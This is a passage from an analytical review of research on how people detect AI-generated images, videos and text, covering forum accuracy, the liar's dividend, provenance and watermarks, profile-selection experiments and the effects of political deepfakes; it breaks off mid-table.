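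This calculation treats a whole thread as the judge. Elmas also scored 594 individual comments that gave both a verdict and a reason, and 66% of them were right. Elmas's claim that always answering "real" would have done better, at 69%, seems to be mistaken, because only 63% of the posts concerned were genuine, and the published precision and recall imply that only about half of the comments were about genuine items. The same precision and recall give individual commenters a d′ of about 0.9, so threads did better than individuals. Some of this advantage may come from members reading earlier comments before deciding.

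Participants in Pavão's experiment and in the one by Tan and colleagues leaned the other way, slightly towards "real". But *Synthetic Realities*, a study of AI-generated and real videos, found a consistent bias towards assuming that videos were AI-generated. A forum devoted to spotting AI presumably attracts suspicious people.

### How false alarms grew

The odds that the community would mislabel a genuine item as AI rose by about 16% a month (log-odds +0.15, p = .007). The odds that it would correctly identify an AI-generated item rose by about 14% a month, although this trend was not quite statistically significant (p = .056).

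A rough calculation of these trends' possible cumulative effect assumes that they were steady for eleven months and that the averages for the whole period applied at its midpoint.

| | May 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated items called AI | 66% | 89% |
| Genuine items called AI | 18% | 53% |
| d′ | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| Response bias | 0.26 | −0.65 |

These are estimates from a fitted trend, and with so few posts a month they could be far off, but they fit the monthly scores. The average score for genuine items reached 46% to 51% in November 2025 and again in February and March 2026, so the comments on them were almost evenly split. Most of the change in the table is in response bias. Members became much more inclined to say "AI" and only slightly worse, if at all, at telling AI from genuine items. Elmas writes in the paper's introduction that accuracy declined, but the analysis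 found no significant change in overall accuracy (p = .22).

Elmas mentions better generators, changing norms on the forum and a different mix of posts as possible causes. Better generators alone should have made fakes harder to catch, but members seem to have caught more of them. Members may have begun to accept weaker evidence of AI because they knew obvious flaws had become rare. Submitters may also have learned which genuine pictures fool members.

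### The reasons in 10,745 comments

The subreddit's rules require members who call something AI to explain why. Elmas searched for comments that gave a verdict followed by a word such as "because" or "since", and found 11,774. Elmas then used language models to remove comments that were not about the item itself, which left 10,745, and to label the verdict and the kinds of reasoning in each.

Elmas tested six models, alone and in every combination, on 150 comments that two people had labelled by hand. For each label, Elmas then used the model or majority vote that best matched the human answers. Picking the best of so many combinations on the same 150 comments makes the models look somewhat more accurate than they would be on new comments.

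| Kind of reasoning | Share of comments | Share of those that concluded "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual detail, such as an odd hand or shadow | 70.5% | 58.5% |
| Plausibility of the scene or of someone producing it | 20.7% | 57.2% |
| Consistency between frames or images | 10.4% | 48.3% |
| Knowledge of AI tools and their typical errors | 8.1% | 37.8% |
| Personal expertise in the subject | 4.4% | 34.9% |
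| Provenance, such as a reverse image search | 3.9% | 31.7% |
| All comments | 100% | 53.1% |

A comment could contain several kinds of reasoning. Elmas calls the plausibility label "context reasoning". It covers arguments about whether the scene could happen and about who would make such a picture and why. One example is the argument that an event this big would have made the news and other people would have filmed it.

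The label leaves out much of what semantic plausibility usually includes. Elmas counts impossible movement and out-of-place objects as perceptual details, and a nurse's objection to a patient's vital signs as expertise. The 20.7% figure therefore probably understates how often people argued from content.

The two human coders also often disagreed about this label. Their Cohen's kappa (κ) was 0.31 for plausibility and 0.76 for provenance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models Elmas chose for the plausibility label missed about half of the comments that the humans finally agreed should have it, and were wrong to mark about four in ten of the comments they marked. Agreement may be better on ordinary comments, because Elmas picked these 150 comments for the fact that models labeled them differently, but small differences in the plausibility figures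 still mean little.

Elmas concludes that people rely too much on perceptual details and neglect more reliable evidence, especially provenance. Finding the original post is plausibly more reliable than examining a hand, but the table shows only whether each argument was for "real" or "AI", not how often each kind was right. The comments on verified posts would allow a rough count. Arguments from provenance may also be rare partly because the subreddit is a guessing game, and its ban on spoilers discourages members from looking up the source.

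### When someone explains the odd scene

Since February 2026, the bot has also published short summaries of the arguments in a thread. Elmas applied the same labels to 821 of them. Plausibility arguments were about as common in the summaries (22.7%) as in the comments (20.7%), but only 30.1% of the summaries that used them leaned towards "AI", compared with 57.2% of the comments that did.

Elmas's explanation is that commenters can easily say a scene looks unlikely, and such objections tend to cancel out over a whole thread. A comment that explains the scene is harder to dismiss, for example when someone recognises the place or knows the mechanism behind a strange movement. The photograph of the Ukrainian serviceman with blue tape on his arm would suit such a thread, because the tape would stop looking suspicious once somebody explained what it is for. Asking whether the content is plausible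 would still be useful in that case if it led to a question that someone else could answer.

Part of the reversal occurred because the summaries leaned towards "AI" less often overall (44.7%, against 53.1% of comments). Relative to these averages, plausibility arguments leaned towards "AI" 4 points more often in comments and 15 points less often in summaries.

The summaries also cover mostly different posts from the comments. The comments come from the whole year, while the summaries start in February 2026, and 774 of the 821 summaries concern requests for help. People may ask for help with different kinds of items from those they choose for a guessing game. Those requests have no verified answers, so it is unknown whether the summaries were right to lean towards "real". Elmas had checked the labelling models only on comments. A better test would compare each summary with the comments in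 its own thread.

Provenance appeared in 20.6% of summaries, more than five times its share of comments. A single member who finds the original can settle a thread, and that finding will appear in the summary even if fifty others commented on hands. Elmas warns that a mistaken claim about the source could settle a thread just as easily.

### Doubt that carries over to the next video

Members of r/RealOrAI look for fakes, but people may also become more suspicious just by seeing them. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara, et al., 2026) tested this at MIT with 100 participants. One group first watched AI-generated videos, while a control group watched human-made videos. Both groups then watched human-made videos.

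The participants who had started with AI videos reported more doubt about the later ones and less confidence in their own judgement, even though the researchers had clearly disclosed which videos were AI-generated. They also felt less socially connected. All of the later videos were genuine, so any extra doubt was misplaced. In a feed that mixed real and AI-generated clips, the same doubt might also help people catch fakes, but the experiment could not measure that.

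Disclosure had a different effect in an experiment by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, reported in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with AI-generated or altered images and six with news photographs. Two of the three groups saw warning labels on three of the AI images. When an image had a label, people's belief that the event had happened fell by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The labels also raised belief in the unlabelled images by about 0.02.

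These results are compatible. When some images are labelled, viewers may assume that an unlabelled image is real, whereas Wolf and colleagues' participants had just watched several convincing AI videos. In the labelling experiment, the rise in belief was clearest for genuine photographs, but the experiment was too small to show whether labels also made people trust unlabelled fakes more.

### Politicians who call genuine recordings fake

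Doubt about a genuine recording can help the person it embarrasses. In 2019, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. A politician caught on camera can say that the recording is a deepfake, and the claim is more believable because deepfakes exist.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. Among participants who had only read about the scandal, the false claim raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. It mostly failed to raise support among those who had seen a video, although supporters rallied to the politician in one video experiment where the statement blamed political opponents.

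In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that politicians could benefit from lying about video evidence too. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in a German online sample a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech, along with the allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the clip was a deepfake.

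| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | After an apology | After a deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, Dade Phelan | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership ability, Robin Comey | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Belief that the clip was manipulated, Dade Phelan | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Belief that the clip was manipulated, Robin Comey | 3.32 | 4.12 |

A rating of 4 for manipulation meant "undecided". Participants who read the deepfake claim about Comey were therefore unsure on average, while those who read the one about Phelan leaned towards believing it.

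Grohmann and colleagues suggest that participants rated the politicians higher because they came to doubt the video. In their analysis, this doubt accounts for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point benefit. Much of the rest may come from comparing the false claim with an apology, which concedes that the embarrassing event happened. In their video experiments, Schiff and colleagues instead compared the false claim with no response, which is harder to beat. The politicians were also largely unknown to a German audience, who had little basis for judging whether either was likely to be drunk at work.

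### A sealed window and a full cup of coffee

A claim that a recording is fake is more persuasive with a reason, and implausible content can provide one. In September 2025, a video showed someone throwing a black bag out of a second-storey window of the White House. Bennett (2025), in *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*, reports that Trump argued the video could not be real because the windows are armoured and do not open. This argument relies on functional plausibility, and outsiders could hardly check it. But hours earlier, a White House official had told TIME that the person was a contractor doing regular maintenance, and maintenance workers may be able to open windows that residents cannot. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, Trump also said that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI".

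In March 2026, during the war with Iran, many people online believed that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, describes how they responded to videos of him alive. They first claimed that he had six fingers in a genuine press briefing. According to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, the extra finger was a bulge in his palm, but the chatbot Grok told users that it was a sign of AI. Netanyahu then posted a video of himself in a café, holding up both hands. Sceptics replied that his movements should have spilled his coffee.

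Spilling coffee concerns physical plausibility, but the doubt began with the false belief that Netanyahu was dead. Someone who believes that will think any new video of him is impossible, however plausible it is otherwise. In terms of Bayes' rule, the prior odds of a fake were already so high that the steady cup of coffee made little difference. The analyst Tal Hagin told BOOM that people start with a conclusion and look for evidence that fits it. When others showed them that one flaw was imaginary, they moved on to the next.

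The best evidence that the video was genuine came from outside it. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and Tuquero matched the beams and shelves behind Netanyahu to those in a September 2025 video of the café. Technical analysis was less conclusive. One company found no signs of AI, while researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results.

### What provenance can settle

Checking provenance does not depend on how likely a scene seems, and sometimes it takes only a few minutes. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show C-17 Globemaster's Real Emergency Landing* (2026) is about a clip of a huge military aircraft coming down in a farm field. The earliest known post disclosed that the scene was AI-generated. Someone later posted the clip on X without the disclosure and asked readers whether they would believe their eyes.

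Some generators also hide a watermark in what they produce, a signal that people cannot see but software can detect. In Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026), such a watermark showed that the clip came from OpenAI's tools. Content credentials are a signed record of how a file was made and edited, attached to the file under a standard called C2PA. A camera can add them to a genuine photograph, so unlike a generator's watermark, they can help show that a recording is real.

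Watermarks and camera credentials are much more informative when present than when absent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of AI-generated videos have a detectable watermark and genuine videos never do. A watermark then proves that a video is AI-generated. A missing watermark has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/1, which lowers the probability of a fake from 50% to 29%. If 5% of genuine videos and no fakes carry valid camera credentials, missing credentials have a ratio of 1/0.95, which raises the probability only from 50% to 51%. A viewer who treats missing credentials as suspicious would reject most genuine videos.

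Credentials often go missing because social media platforms strip them from files during upload. In *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media*, Paoli (2026) reports that Microsoft has asked platforms to preserve them. Elmas cites research in which attackers who knew how a method worked removed or forged the fingerprints of AI-generated images in more than 80% of cases. A forged fingerprint on a genuine photograph would produce a false alarm that appears to be backed by technical proof.

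According to The Decoder, Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* modelled 60 combinations of credentials, watermarks and fingerprints (codes for matching a file with a known original). Only 20 allowed "high-confidence authentication", which requires either valid credentials that match the file or a watermark that leads to such credentials stored elsewhere. Microsoft recommends that public tools show only these high-confidence results.

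Accurate information can also mislead. Digital Watch's *Microsoft outlines challenges in verifying AI-generated media* reports researchers' warning that subtle edits can make real content seem fake. For example, someone could brighten one corner of a damaging photograph with an AI tool. If the tool recorded the edit and a platform then labeled the photograph "AI", many viewers might dismiss the whole picture.

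Provenance also does not establish whether a recording shows what its caption claims. During the rumours about Netanyahu, people shared videos of a burning house as proof that an Iranian missile had killed his brother. The videos had nothing to do with the family, so the caption would have been false even with valid camera credentials.

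## Personal profiles selected to seem human

Someone reading a stranger's dating profile usually has no record of where the text came from. They also don't know the writer, so they can't judge whether that person would say such a thing. They have to rely on their ideas about how people and AI systems write. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) tested these ideas in six experiments with 4,600 participants in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*.

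### Hosts, dates and freelancers

Jakesch and colleagues collected real profiles of Airbnb hosts, members of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on Guru.com. To generate similar ones, they further trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on the host profiles and its larger successor, GPT-3, on the dating and professional profiles. None of the generated profiles was longer than 90 words.

In the three main experiments, 2,000 people judged host profiles, 1,000 judged dating profiles and 1,000 judged professional profiles. Participants knew that AI had written some of the profiles. Their answers ranged from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written", and the researchers counted "not sure" as a sign of suspicion.

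Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. Offering some of those judging dating profiles an extra $3 for getting at least nine of twelve right did not improve accuracy, and neither did telling some of those judging professional profiles after each answer whether it was correct.

Participants did, though, agree with each other slightly more often than if they had guessed at random (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07). They evidently shared some ideas about AI writing that didn't help them.

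### Which cues were valid

To identify these ideas, the researchers measured about 180 features of the profiles by computer and asked 1,300 other people which profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They then fitted two statistical models to the most relevant features. One predicted whether participants suspected that AI had written a profile, and the other predicted whether it had.

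| Feature of the profile | Change in odds that readers suspect AI | Change in odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +10.5% | +23.3% |
| Repetitive content | +8.3% | +47.0% |
| Conversational words | −5.3% | −10.2% |
| Grammatical errors | +4.8% | −14.9% |
| Rare word pairs | +4.2% | −33.4% |
| Long words | +3.4% | −21.7% |
| Contractions | −5.3% | +13.4% |
| First-person pronouns | −7.5% | no clear difference |
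| Family words | −9.0% | no clear difference |

The sizes depend on how the researchers scaled each feature, so the signs are more informative. Readers were right about nonsense, repetition and conversational words but wrong about the next four features. For example, they suspected profiles with grammatical errors, which were more often human. First-person pronouns and mentions of family made a profile seem human but were about equally common in human and generated profiles.

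Nonsense is the feature closest to semantic plausibility, and it was weak evidence that a profile was AI-generated. Labellers judged 13.6% of the AI profiles and 9.6% of the human profiles nonsensical, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. The ratio for repetition was about 1.8.

Classifying a profile as AI-generated if at least one in three labellers found it nonsensical or repetitive would have been right 58.8% of the time, more often than the participants were. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people can notice useful signs but judge less accurately because they also rely on misleading ones. That probably explains part of the difference, but the rule also combined the opinions of two or three people, while each participant judged alone.

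### Choosing the profiles that readers would believe

If readers share mistaken ideas, a forger can exploit them. The researchers tested this in three further experiments, one for each kind of profile.

They first built models to predict participants' answers. One used features of the text, and another, a small version of GPT-2, took the profile text itself as input. On new profiles, the models correctly predicted 57.6% and 58.1% of the answers, respectively. This is a modest result, since always predicting "human" would have been correct about 54% of the time.

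The researchers then had the original generators write many new profiles, scored them with the prediction models and kept the 20% that seemed most likely to pass as human. Nobody rewrote the profiles or told the generators what readers like. New participants, about 200 for each kind of profile, then judged a mixture of 100 human, 100 unselected and 100 selected profiles.

| Profiles | Judged human |
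|---|---|
| Written by people | 51.7% |
| Written by AI, unselected | 51.6% |
| Written by AI, selected | 65.7% |

The effect was largest for professional profiles, where the researchers combined both kinds of prediction model and readers judged 71% of the selected profiles human. Individual answers are noisy and hard to predict, but the models only needed to detect a leaning that many readers share.

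Readers suspected 34.3% of the selected profiles and 48.3% of the human ones, so suspicion was a reversed cue, with a likelihood ratio of 0.71 and a d′ of about −0.36. In an equal mix of human and selected profiles, readers would be right 43% of the time, and reversing every answer would raise their accuracy to 57%.

One of the selected professional profiles begins, "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two." It then describes life in Iowa and a love of making people laugh. It has a few mistakes in English and never mentions an occupation. An unselected AI profile lists thirty years of work in computing and several degrees, as one would expect from a freelancer looking for work.

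A person can also do the selecting, as the curation of AI-generated images showed. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Köbis and Mossink in which readers found AI-generated text especially hard to detect when a human had picked the best examples. A prediction model can sort through thousands of texts without the fatigue that would affect a person.

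### How selection removes and then reverses a cue

Suppose 40% of human profiles mention family, but only 20% of one generator's profiles do. Readers who trust profiles that mention family are then using a valid cue. A forger uses the generator to make 1,000 profiles, 200 of which mention family, then throws away some of the other 800 and posts all the remaining profiles. Readers see equal numbers of human and AI profiles.

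| Discarded by the forger | AI profiles posted | AI profiles that mention family | Human profiles that mention family | Likelihood ratio | Share of family profiles that are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 400 of 1,000 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 500 | 500 | 200 (40%) | 200 of 500 | 1 | 50% |
| 750 | 250 | 200 (80%) | 100 of 250 | 2 | 67% |

Discarding 500 profiles makes a mention of family useless for telling human profiles from AI ones, even though the generator hasn't changed. After 750 are discarded, a mention of family is a sign of AI, and readers who still take it as a sign of a human will be wrong more often than right about the profiles they find most convincing.

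In general, if a share *a* of the generated items has the cue and the forger keeps a fraction *r* of the items without it, the share among the posted items is

*a* / (*a* + *r*(1 − *a*))

As *r* falls, this share rises towards 1. The cue reverses when this share passes the share among genuine items, which happens here when *r* is 0.375 (300 out of 800).

Mentioning family makes an individual profile more believable, so a forger who wants each profile to succeed will keep only those that mention it, whatever proportion of real people do. Selecting profiles with a prediction model trained on readers' answers would have the same effect, because the model scores each profile by whether readers would believe it and doesn't account for the ordinary variety of human profiles. A video generator trained on viewers' marks could similarly produce believable features more often than they occur in real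 videos.

Selection with a different aim need not have this effect. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), researchers had language models write 20 replies to a message and, in one procedure, kept the reply closest in meaning to the one a person had written. Perfect selection of this kind would make the two groups alike and bring the ratio to 1, with no reason to expect it to go past 1.

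Unlike the invented profiles, the profiles in the experiments didn't all start from a valid cue. Family words already had a ratio of about 1, so any selection for them would have made them misleading. Contractions were misleading even before selection.

### Faces that seem more real than photographs

A cue can also point to the wrong answer when no forger has studied readers' beliefs. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed 124 white American adults photographs of white people and white faces generated by the image model StyleGAN2. Participants judged 65.9% of the AI faces and 51.1% of the photographs to be real people. Their d′ was −0.49, which means they distinguished between the two groups but in the wrong direction.

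Miller and colleagues propose that a generator tends to reproduce the most common features of its training data, so its faces are more average than real ones. In a second experiment, 610 people who had not been told about AI rated the same faces on 14 qualities. They rated the AI faces as better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the real ones. Participants in the first experiment had taken all three qualities as signs of a real person.

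Participants used some other cues correctly, such as the greater attractiveness of the AI faces, but not enough to make up for their mistakes. A computer model given only the 14 average ratings identified 94% of the faces. As with the nonsensical profiles, people could notice useful differences and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Those who misjudged the most AI faces also tended to be the most confident.

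When Miller and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment, they found the reversal for white faces but not for others. Among the others, people judged 50.5% of AI faces and 51.3% of photographs to be real. Training data may explain this, since about 69% of the faces used to train StyleGAN2 were white. The AI faces had also been screened for obvious artifacts, but the screening was the same for every group, so it can't account for the difference.

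Liking a work can mislead people in the same way. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged 50 pictures, about half of them made by AI. People were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if they chose it as their favourite, and this held equally for AI pictures. In a separate set of poems, readers tended to attribute the ones they rated highly to people. But they gave the AI-written poems higher ratings, so a high rating was weak evidence of an AI author.

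### Whether readers have learned new cues

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are old models, and in 2022 few people had read much AI writing. Many have since read a lot of it, so they may have replaced their mistaken ideas with better ones.

The strongest evidence for this comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), in which participants read 300 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by AI models under the same titles. In the first batch, four people who rarely or never used AI for writing identified 57% of the AI articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI. Five people who often used it identified 93% of the AI articles and mistook only 3% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

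The experienced readers knew which words AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the inexperienced ones distrusted any fancy word or neutral tone. Each experienced reader also had favourite cues. One noticed that people quoted in the AI articles were often called Emily or Sarah, and another checked whether quotations sounded like speech.

Five people are too few to establish that experience made the difference. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, found no relation between accuracy and how often their 254 Czech participants used AI. But they asked about AI use of any kind and showed passages of about 100 words, whereas the experienced readers in the American study worked with AI text and read whole articles.

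Feedback did help the Czech participants. Each saw 17 pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o, and tried to pick the human one. Those who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the rest. Choosing between two texts is easier than judging one, so these scores correspond to d′ values of only about 0.55 and 0.19. Participants without feedback tended to assume that AI writing would be stiff and formal, and they were least accurate when they felt most confident. Those given feedback relied less on these assumptions.

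It is unclear why feedback worked here and failed with the professional profiles. Seeing both texts side by side may make their differences easier to spot, and GPT-4o's text may have had more recognisable patterns than text from a GPT-3 model trained on real profiles.

Expert readers have done well in other languages too. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 researchers and students who worked with language models averaged 87.6% accuracy, mostly on paired texts in nine languages. Accuracy was about 50% for Vietnamese Wikipedia passages and for tweets in Arabic dialects. The one person who judged the Arabic tweets took 85% of GPT-4o's Levantine tweets for human, but only 69% of the real ones.

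Other readers still have difficulty telling AI-written text from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review, describes eight spine surgeons who could not distinguish AI-written personal statements for fellowship applications from those written by humans. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants gave human and AI-written news almost the same ratings, although their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items. *A moral Turing test* found that people still treat first-person wording as a sign of a human author.

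*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) is the closest recent match to the professional profiles. Readers attributed 43% of the altered posts to AI but only about 22% of the human ones, so their cues had a likelihood ratio of almost 2. The paper's conclusion that readers do not notice when AI has altered a post is therefore too strong. Telling the models not to sound like AI didn't make the posts harder to detect.

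### How long learned cues last

Even if people can't tell AI-generated texts from human ones, the texts still differ in plenty of ways that readers could learn from. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked current AI models to judge texts without any special training. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones.

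A cue learned from one model may not work for another. People often cite the em dash as a sign of AI, but in tests reported in *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), Llama models used none, while GPT-4.1 used about seven per 1,000 words even when told not to. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers of translated fiction who relied on popular ideas of this kind did no better than chance.

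Russell and colleagues also tried to fool their experienced readers. They asked the five to list their cues, gave the list to OpenAI's o1-pro and told it to write articles that avoided them. The readers' majority vote was still right about all 60 articles in that batch. However, one reader had come to treat slang and contractions as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both freely. This reader identified none of the 30 AI articles and wrongly suspected one of the human ones.

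The other four did well partly because they relied on different cues, and an article that avoids one person's cues may still contain another's. This is a good argument against the claim that readers are bound to be fooled, but it is less reassuring about selection, because telling a model what to avoid is a weaker attack than the one Jakesch and colleagues used. A closer equivalent would be to generate thousands of articles, predict how the experienced readers would judge them, keep the most convincing fifth and show those to other experienced readers.

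Many users make little or no effort to hide their use of AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), people were good at spotting AI-written survey answers, probably because respondents were not trying to avoid detection. Experienced readers may therefore catch most of the AI text they see but still be vulnerable to text selected to fool them.

### Sounding human and being plausible

In the profile experiments, 40% of participants' explanations concerned content, but most of these were not about plausibility. Participants mentioned specific details in 14% of explanations and family or biography in 6%. Only about 14% concerned whether the content made sense, was consistent or was likely. One participant doubted a profile because a full-time manager at a nuclear plant wouldn't travel enough to care about hotel amenities.

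That objection relies on knowledge of nuclear plants, and its strength doesn't depend on which model wrote the profile. Trusting the grandmother from Iowa requires believing that AI doesn't write about grandchildren. Neither her profile nor the computer engineer's contains anything unlikely. If anything, hers is the odder of the two, because she is a freelancer who mentions her grandchildren but not her trade. It still fit readers' idea of human writing.

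People's ideas of human writing also vary with the setting. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons given by students in Vermont with those of Wikipedia editors who had flagged pages as AI-generated. The students associated AI with a neutral tone and a lack of opinions, while the editors associated it with enthusiasm and promotional language. Each group suspected writing that was out of place in its own setting. This is close to social plausibility, but it concerns how something is said rather than what is said. Some students did object to content, when a text expressed an opinion they thought no human would hold.

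Readers' knowledge of the world goes out of date more slowly than their beliefs about AI, but a forger can defeat both by choosing which profiles to use. Labellers found 9.6% of the human-written profiles nonsensical. If a forger discarded every generated profile that seemed odd, the percentage among the fakes would be lower, and an odd claim would then be slight evidence that a human wrote the profile.

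## What forgers gain and lose by keeping content plausible

A forger can make plausibility useless as a cue by choosing only content that nobody finds odd, as the selected profiles showed. But this limits a forger who wants to change people's minds. A fake speech in which a politician repeats a familiar position may convince nearly everyone that it is real, but it will barely change what they believe about the politician.

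### Acceptance and effect

If a fake has no effect on people who reject it, its expected effect on a viewer is

chance that the viewer accepts it × effect on a viewer who accepts it

In the Pelosi experiment, 69.6% of viewers believed the plausible video, a call for unity, and 38.5% believed the out-of-character speeches. To have as much influence overall, an out-of-character speech would therefore have to change the views of each person who believes it at least 1.8 times as much as the plausible one does (0.696/0.385). That threshold falls to about 1.5 if the viewers whose comments were unclear also believed the video.

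A factor of 1.8 is easy to reach, because a speech that tells people nothing new has almost no effect.

The forger's best choice of content depends on how fast acceptance falls as the content gets stranger. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a probability *q* that a politician holds some view, and becomes certain of it after accepting a clip in which the politician expresses it. The viewer's belief then rises by 1 − *q*. If the chance of acceptance is also *q*, the expected rise is *q*(1 − *q*). This is highest at *q* = 0.5, so the forger gains most from a view that the viewer thinks the politician is as likely as not to hold.

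But acceptance may not fall that fast. If it falls in a straight line from 70% for a view the politician certainly holds to 35% for one that seems impossible, the expected rise is 0.35(1 − *q*²), which is largest for the most absurd statement. The Pelosi experiment tested only two levels of plausibility, so it can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

The formula also treats everyone who accepts a clip the same. Some people who accepted the out-of-character speeches probably hadn't taken in what was said, so the speeches can't have changed their opinions much. Others may have accepted a damaging speech because they already thought badly of the politician, so their opinions had the least room to fall. The number of viewers matters too. An outrageous clip may spread further than a dull one, but it is also more likely to prompt a quick denial.

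A more basic problem is that the call for unity was not an attack. A forger trying to harm Pelosi would choose between a mild smear and an extreme one, and the 1.8 doesn't measure that difference.

*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* measured both credibility and damage. The plausible deepfake was more credible, but the implausible ones did more to delegitimise the politician. If the damage is an average over everyone who saw each version, as is usual in such experiments, it already reflects both how many viewers believed the clip and how much it affected them, so the forger did better with implausible content. The people who believed the implausible clips may have been badly shocked, and those who did not believe them may have thought less of the politician anyway.

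### Two views of political deepfakes

Some philosophers doubt that deepfakes are well suited to believable political lies. The technology can make a politician look and sound right, but viewers also compare the content with what they know. In a country with competing parties and a capable press, they know a fair amount and can soon learn more. The politician's party has a strong incentive to expose a fake, and reporters can ask who else was in the room. A forger who wants to be believed is therefore pushed towards things the politician might well have said, which do little harm. On this view deepfakes can still do serious harm, but only if much else goes wrong too.

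The reasons people gave for doubting the Pelosi deepfakes support this argument, but 38.5% accepted an out-of-character speech as real. That counts against the argument, especially since few politicians are as familiar as Pelosi.

Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, agrees that deepfakes have not swung elections, but does not find this reassuring. One example is a 2023 advertisement for Ron DeSantis, then seeking the Republican presidential nomination, with fake pictures of Donald Trump embracing the unpopular health adviser Anthony Fauci. DeSantis suspended his campaign half a year later. This is weak evidence that the advertisement failed, since a losing campaign can still run an effective advertisement. Cavedon-Taylor also cites an analysis of similar attempts in ten other countries in 2023, which concluded that they had little effect on the results.

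Cavedon-Taylor's explanation is that politics is so full of spin and lies that voters are unmoved by a suspicious clip, and forgers have little reason to make one. The catch-22 is that if reforms made politicians more honest, voters would presumably become more trusting, and a deepfake could do real damage. Deepfakes are therefore a reason against such reforms, though not necessarily a decisive one. Cavedon-Taylor offers this as a possibility to prepare for, not as a forecast.

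If the believability argument is right, an informed public and a good press protect voters from deepfakes. Cavedon-Taylor holds that widespread distrust protects them instead. The two views therefore imply opposite policies for a country that wants to limit the harm.

The catch-22 rests on the assumption that voters who trust politicians will also trust clips of them. But politicians who kept their word would have more consistent public records, so a clip that contradicted the record would stand out more, and voters could trust politicians more while being harder to fool about them. Cavedon-Taylor considers a different objection, that honest politicians would help by condemning fakes of their opponents, and replies that honesty doesn't require this of them.

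The views also differ over whether a fake has to be believed. Cavedon-Taylor, following the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris, argues that a clip of a candidate committing some taboo act could expose the candidate to ridicule even among people who know it is fake, because they would still associate the candidate with the act. If so, the forger's formula leaves out an important effect and makes plausibility seem more important than it is.

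### Damage without belief

Hameleers, Van der Meer, Dobber and Tulin (2026) published an experiment in *Communication Research* titled *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*. According to Petrova (2026) in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands took part over a week in 2021. They answered one survey, a second two days later and a third three days after that.

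Participants saw either a genuine political address or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigrants. The researchers chose both messages to contradict what the public knew of the speaker. Some participants also read a warning before the video, with advice on spotting false news, or a fact-check afterwards that refuted it point by point.

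In both countries, people found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine videos, but the deepfakes still lowered their opinion of the politician. The drop was largest among the politician's supporters, since opponents already had a low opinion. The American participants did not become more sympathetic to the riot. In the United States, seeing the video twice lowered opinion of the politician further without making the claims more believable. By the end of the week, most of the effect had faded in both countries.

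This does not show that the people who recognised the fake were the ones who thought less of the politician. Although average credibility was low, a minority could have believed the clip, and a sharp drop in their opinion of the politician could have lowered the average for the whole group. The fact-checks are better evidence that the video did damage without being believed. They made people even less likely to think it was real, but did not restore the politician's reputation. If the damage had depended only on belief, it should have shrunk as belief in the video fell.

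Petrova gives no figures for the size of the drop, but the formula can show how much such an effect would matter. Suppose that viewers who do not accept a clip feel a fraction *k* of its effect on those who do, whichever speech they see. The out-of-character speech then needs an effect larger than the plausible one's by a factor of

(0.696 + 0.304*k*) / (0.385 + 0.615*k*)

| *k* | Factor needed |
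|---|---|
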